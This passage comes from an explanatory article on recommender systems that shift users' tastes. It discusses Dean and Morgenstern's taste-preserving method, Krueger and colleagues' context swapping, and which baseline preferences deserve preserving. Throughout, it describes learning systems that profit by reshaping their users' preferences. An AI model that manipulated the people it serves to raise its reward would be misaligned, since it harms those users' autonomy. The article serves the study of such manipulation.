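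For larger catalogues, the probabilities must make the initial taste the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ over the items shown, which is the direction the feed strengthens most. A standard optimization program can find such probabilities if they exist. They exist only if the initial taste is a positive mix of the available items (with any disliked item counted in reverse) and the mix doesn't give too much weight to items far from that taste. The original two-video catalogue fails in practice because its videos are at right angles, so an even mix strengthens every combination of cooking and football equally and doesn't correct a drift.

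Dean and Morgenstern prove that under further conditions, the total loss grows only logarithmically with time. This guarantee requires users to become less impressionable at a certain rate, and it takes a very long time to apply. With the step size η/(t + s), the bound on the deviation is uninformative until the number of videos shown is about 29 times s. If the constant in the proof is near its stated upper limit, s has to exceed 100 million in the example above. The method may work much sooner than the proof guarantees. Tastes approached their target in a plot of 100 simulated runs, but nobody has shown that the method works on real people.

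The service also has to identify the user's initial taste. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which it can do this from the user's reactions to recommendations, although every recommendation changes the taste being measured. Keeping the taste in place also lowers engagement. The two videos in the example each have an affinity of about 0.87 indefinitely, while showing just one of them would raise its affinity toward 1, so a company that retrained for engagement would abandon the mix.

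### Removing the reward for changing users

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which is meant to stop a shift from helping the system that caused it. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and regularly swap copies. If a learner changes its environment to gain an advantage later, it will have moved on by then, and another learner will benefit instead.

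The seven-day A/B test between recommenders X and Y shows how this might work on a platform. Y started one click a day behind X and won the week only because its users were forming a habit. If the habit is opening the app, whichever recommender is running, and the two groups of users swap recommenders every day, both recommenders benefit about equally from the habit. X then wins because it gets one more click than Y would from the same user on the same day. But swapping would also hide slow improvements that users would welcome, such as learning to trust a recommender that gives good advice.

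In Krueger and colleagues' two simple tests, the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction task, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners trained without selection. The main exception was a small population of ten learners with selection at every step, where up to 20% of actions in the prisoner's dilemma were still cooperative. Context swapping was not effective in the simulated news site, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that recommenders need other remedies.

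The failure matters because the news site is much closer to a real recommender than the two simple tests are. Swapping removes a learner's reward for changing users, but it doesn't stop recommendations from changing them. It also doesn't help users who have already changed, since all the competing recommenders serve them in that state.

### Which tastes should a system preserve?

Designing a recommender to preserve users' initial tastes is still a choice about what people should like. Those tastes are only the ones users had when measurement began. If the cooking fan moves to a new service after watching twenty cooking videos elsewhere, the new service will record a strong preference for cooking. By preserving that taste, it would entrench a shift that another company caused. Three quarters of the participants in the X experiment were already using the algorithmic feed when the researchers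 first surveyed them, so the feed may have partly shaped their initial opinions.

Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" baseline. Their random-feed baseline allows for natural changes in preferences, but it still starts from whatever tastes people have when the comparison begins.

Another problem with Dean and Morgenstern's method is that it resists change from any source. Suppose a friend gets the user in the 30-degree example interested in opera, which neither video features. Each video strengthens the old taste by 7.5% on average and doesn't affect the new interest, so after the rescaling about half of a small change would be gone within ten videos. The correction that protects users from the recommender's random fluctuations also weakens the friend's influence. To treat the two differently, the service would have to know which changes it had caused, and it can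 only learn that by comparing its users with people whose feeds it has varied.
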